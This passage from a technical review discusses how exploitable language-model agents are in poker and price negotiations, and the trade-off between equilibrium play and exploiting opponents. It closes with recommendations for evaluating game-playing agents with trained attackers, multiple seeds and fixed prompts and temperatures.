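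Two months later, Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, reported that expert advice could cut these losses considerably. Their program identifies the situation, such as the type of hand and the betting so far, and gives the language model the relevant advice from a library written by experienced players. It also limits the model to reasonable actions. The table gives losses to GTO Wizard AI in mbb/h, with the reported margins:

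| Model | Ordinary prompt | With expert advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 132 ± 25 | 57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 ± 44 | 80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 170 ± 28 | 87 ± 64 |

With the advice, all three models did better against GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot did, which lost 194 mbb/h. These results are little evidence of how exploitable the models are, because local best response won about twenty times as much against the 2016 version of Slumbot as GTO Wizard AI won against Slumbot. Li and colleagues have also published their program, so an opponent can read the advice and practise against a copy.

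Provost and colleagues separate *value mistakes*, which lose chips even to an equilibrium player, from *frequency mistakes*, in which a player uses the right actions in the wrong proportions. Their benchmark's opponent, GTO Wizard AI, doesn't adapt to other players, so it punishes only value mistakes. The over-bluffing player in Kuhn poker makes a pure frequency mistake. This loses nothing extra against Kuhn's solution, so a benchmark of this kind would miss it.

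The language models are probably highly exploitable, because they mix their actions much less than GTO Wizard AI does. In one common situation before the shared cards appear, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its very best hands, so an opponent could infer from a re-raise that it held one of them. This is good evidence of a weakness, but it doesn't show how much a best response would win.

Reinforcement learning has had mixed results. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in several ways and tested it over 100 games against a CFR+ player. The results are in chips:

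| Training | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker |
|---|---|---|
| None | −36 | −68.5 |
| Imitation, then self-play with rewards for winning | −14 | −103.5 |
| Imitation, then policy-gradient training with rewards from a poker solver | −2 | −34 |

Self-play seemed to help in Kuhn poker and hurt in Leduc, but 100 games is a very small sample. If the result of a Leduc hand varies by about 4 chips, luck alone moves the total by about 40, although replaying the same deals with the seats swapped removes some of that luck. Another version of the model, which uses a solver to choose its actions, lost only 3 chips in Leduc. Its play depends mainly on the solver and on whether the model calls it correctly.

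*Beyond Reasoning* reports that the reinforcement-learning agent Solly won 55% of 1,000 hands of Liar's Poker against OpenAI's o3. The language models' bids were closely related to their hands, which gave the next player information.

Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, looked at individual decisions instead of winnings. They tested three language models with 12 to 14 billion parameters in five games, including Kuhn and Leduc poker, against four opponents. In 38 combinations of model, game and opponent, an equilibrium player would vary its action with the situation, but in 10 of these the language model never did. In separate replies, the models also gave estimates of their opponents' hidden information. Their actions were best responses to those estimates between 39% and 53% of the time, compared with about 37% by chance.

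No one appears to have published an exact exploitability figure for a language-model agent, although the measurement would be fairly easy in Kuhn poker. A sample of 1,000 decisions in each of the game's twelve information states would give the model's action probabilities to within about 1.6 percentage points (one standard error), and computing a best response to them takes almost no time. Researchers already train language models on this game. *SPIRAL* (2025), for example, describes policy-gradient self-play in which one model plays both seats.

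### Language models in price negotiations

Unlike poker, bargaining can benefit both sides, and both miss out if they fail to agree. An opponent can still exploit a negotiator by pushing the price too far.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) describes negotiations between pairs of language models over goods such as rice and soap. Each buyer had a maximum price and each seller a minimum. In some trials, only one side knew both limits. Theory predicts that the informed side will get most of the gain from trade, but with all five models tested it got only 28% to 42%. The informed side tended to give way to extreme opening offers, and an opponent could exploit this tendency without any training.

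They then used policy gradients to train Qwen3-8B as a seller against a fixed copy of the original model as the buyer. With one training method, the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on deals it could have refused. This training roughly approximates a best response, and it exposed a serious weakness in the original model. Each run took at most 192 GPU-hours, a modest amount of compute if the same buyer handles many purchases.

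Training the buyer and seller together produced a pair that favoured the seller and made fewer deals, which reduced the total gain by up to 14% of what was available. Exploitability would not measure this loss, because it falls on both sides together.

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter buyer against one language-model seller. They blocked any seller reply that went below cost, because the buyer might otherwise have learned to exploit those errors rather than to negotiate. The trained buyer got better prices than much larger models and still did well against sellers with hostile personas. However, a seller told to be hostile is a weaker test than one trained specifically to beat this buyer.

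### The trade-off between safety and profit

Equilibrium play is cautious and can give up much of what a player could win from a flawed opponent. Against the over-bluffing first player in Kuhn poker, Kuhn's solution wins a third as much as a best response. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) therefore aims to go beyond equilibrium play by learning to exploit an opponent's mistakes.

*StratFormer* (2026) warns that a best response can itself become highly exploitable if the model of the opponent is wrong. In the Kuhn example, the best response always bluffs with a jack and always calls with a queen, so it loses heavily to a first player who stops bluffing and calls with every queen.

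The second player can compromise by using the best response in some hands, chosen at random, and Kuhn's solution in the rest. These are the second player's average winnings in mbb/h:

| Share of hands using the best response | Against the over-bluffer | In the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +56 | +56 |
| 25% | +83 | 0 |
| 50% | +111 | −56 |
| 100% | +167 | −167 |

For each extra chip the best response can win compared with equilibrium play, it risks losing two. If the opponent is either the over-bluffer or someone prepared for the switch, the best response has a higher expected profit than equilibrium play only when the over-bluffer is more than twice as likely. Even then, a player who can't afford a large loss might prefer the 25% mixture, which wins 50% more than equilibrium play against the over-bluffer and breaks even in the worst case.

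Some language models seem to make this switch without being told to. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) finds that even strong models stop randomizing against weaker opponents and exploit their patterns instead. This works while the opponent stays weak, but a skilled opponent could play badly on purpose and then take advantage of the change.

The worst case can also be too strict a standard in security. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024) argues that preparing for the worst possible attacker can give poor results in practice, and treats an attacker with limited knowledge of the network as the most realistic case. A defender with a limited budget has good reason to focus on likely attacks. But attackers can learn about a network by probing it, so a defence that assumes they know little needs testing against attackers who have had time to learn.

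### What a buyer or reviewer should ask for

A developer should be able to train the same program in a smaller version of its game and report the exact exploitability. With the free software from Rudolph and colleagues, this no longer takes much computing. The calculation must use the game's real rules, even if the agent learns its own model of the game. *NashDreamer* trains such an agent but computes exploitability in the true game, including every chance event with its exact probability. High exploitability in the small game is a strong warning, but low exploitability there doesn't guarantee the same in the full game, as the poker programs that solved simplified versions of hold'em showed.

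The full game therefore needs trained attackers too. Yu and colleagues train a new PPO attacker against the fixed policy at each checkpoint they evaluate. A report on such a test should state how many games the attacker played, how much computation and what access to the program it had, and whether its winnings were still rising when training stopped. Without these details, a failure to find an exploit means little. The cyclic attack on KataGo took a sizeable fraction of KataGo's training computation, so an attacker with a thousandth of the defender's computation is not a demanding test. The radar results are a good reason to use several kinds of attacker.

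Results should cover several random seeds. In one game that Rudolph and colleagues tested, PSRO with the same settings found an equilibrium with some seeds but not others. An average over seeds describes the training method, but a buyer receives a single network, so the developer should report the worst seed as well as the average, and attack the network that the buyer will use. If the developer used exploitability to choose the settings, the final figures should come from new seeds.

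The test also has to include everything that affects how the program chooses its actions. A program that searches during play should be attacked while searching, with the same thinking time it will have in real games. The cyclic attacker won less often as KataGo searched more, so a result at one search setting doesn't show how exploitable the program is at another. If the program will always take its most likely action, as Heinrich and Silver's did in matches, the attackers should face that version rather than the mixed policy.

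For a language model, the sampling temperature and the prompt are part of the policy. Kingston and colleagues found that at temperature 0, where a model always gives its most likely answer, its action never changed with the situation in 16 of 46 combinations of model, game and opponent. At 0.2, the number fell to 5. When Foster asked for immediate answers, one model chose an action 48 percentage points more often when its button was labelled Z than when it was labelled W. A developer who changes the prompt after the test should therefore run the attackers again.
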